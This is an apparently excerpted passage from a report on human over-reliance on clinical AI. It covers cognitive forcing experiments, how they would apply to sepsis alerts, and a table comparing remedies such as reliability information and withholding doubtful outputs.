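Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, and some of these also saw the AI's confidence when that was low. The others had to decide before seeing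 the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it in 64% of choices with the ordinary displays and 48% with cognitive forcing. Correct choices rose from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right. The three kinds of forcing did not differ reliably, and adding the AI's confidence to the ordinary display made no clear difference.

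Average performance did not improve. The rounded averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary displays and 67% with forcing. Forcing helped when the AI was wrong and seems to have reduced accuracy slightly when it was right, the reverse of the effect that the language model's explanations had on lay people judging moles. Forcing would therefore suit a model that is often wrong better than one that is nearly always right.

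Participants rated the system as more complex when it used forcing. Most of the benefit went to people who enjoy hard thinking, who also liked and trusted the forcing versions less. When the AI was wrong, people generally did best with the designs they liked least, so a hospital that chose its display by asking staff which they preferred could easily pick the wrong one.

The effect may not carry over to clinical judgement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the skin experiments, first asking people for their own diagnosis also made little difference to their final accuracy.

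Forcing is also hard to apply to sepsis alerts. A radiologist can easily read a scan before seeing the AI's opinion, but a nurse cannot form a view about sepsis before the alert, because the alert is meant to raise the possibility and its appearance reveals the AI's opinion. Waiting 30 seconds for each of the ward's 114 alerts would also take staff 57 minutes, mostly on patients without sepsis. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision, but the system would then need a way to detect when its own output was doubtful.

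### How the options compare

| Option | How it should help | Evidence from clinicians | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited adjustment | People accept a model they can correct | None in these experiments | A limit can block a justified correction |
| Readable model | Clinicians can check the whole calculation | Little, and none that isolates readability | Possible loss of accuracy; detail can distract from an unusual case |
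| Reliability information | Clinicians learn when to doubt an output | Rezaeian and colleagues: low confidence brought caution, high confidence over-reliance | Needs local data; a confident error is more persuasive |
| Withholding | Clinicians do not see doubtful outputs | Jabbour and colleagues: unneeded treatment back to baseline, missed treatment still raised | Silence can look like reassurance |
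| Judgement first | Clinicians think before they see the output | Xu and colleagues: possibly less deference, similar accuracy | Time and effort; poorly suited to alerts |

None of the experiments in this section measured participants' decisions about their own patients. Limited adjustment and cognitive forcing appear never to have been tested in live care as remedies for misplaced reliance on a risk score. The other three remedies are in use in some form, but nobody seems to have isolated their effects. Hospitals have relied on readable rules for decades without comparing them with an opaque model of equal accuracy. COMPOSER withholds some scores, but San Diego introduced that feature together with the rest of the system.

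Reliability information is probably the easiest to try. A hospital that already logs its alerts could show randomly chosen wards what share of local alerts are true, without changing the model. It would have to follow the patients whose alerts staff dismissed as well as those they treated, because staff who learn that only 14% of their alerts are true may sensibly start fewer antibiotics, or may stop checking on patients when an alert fires.
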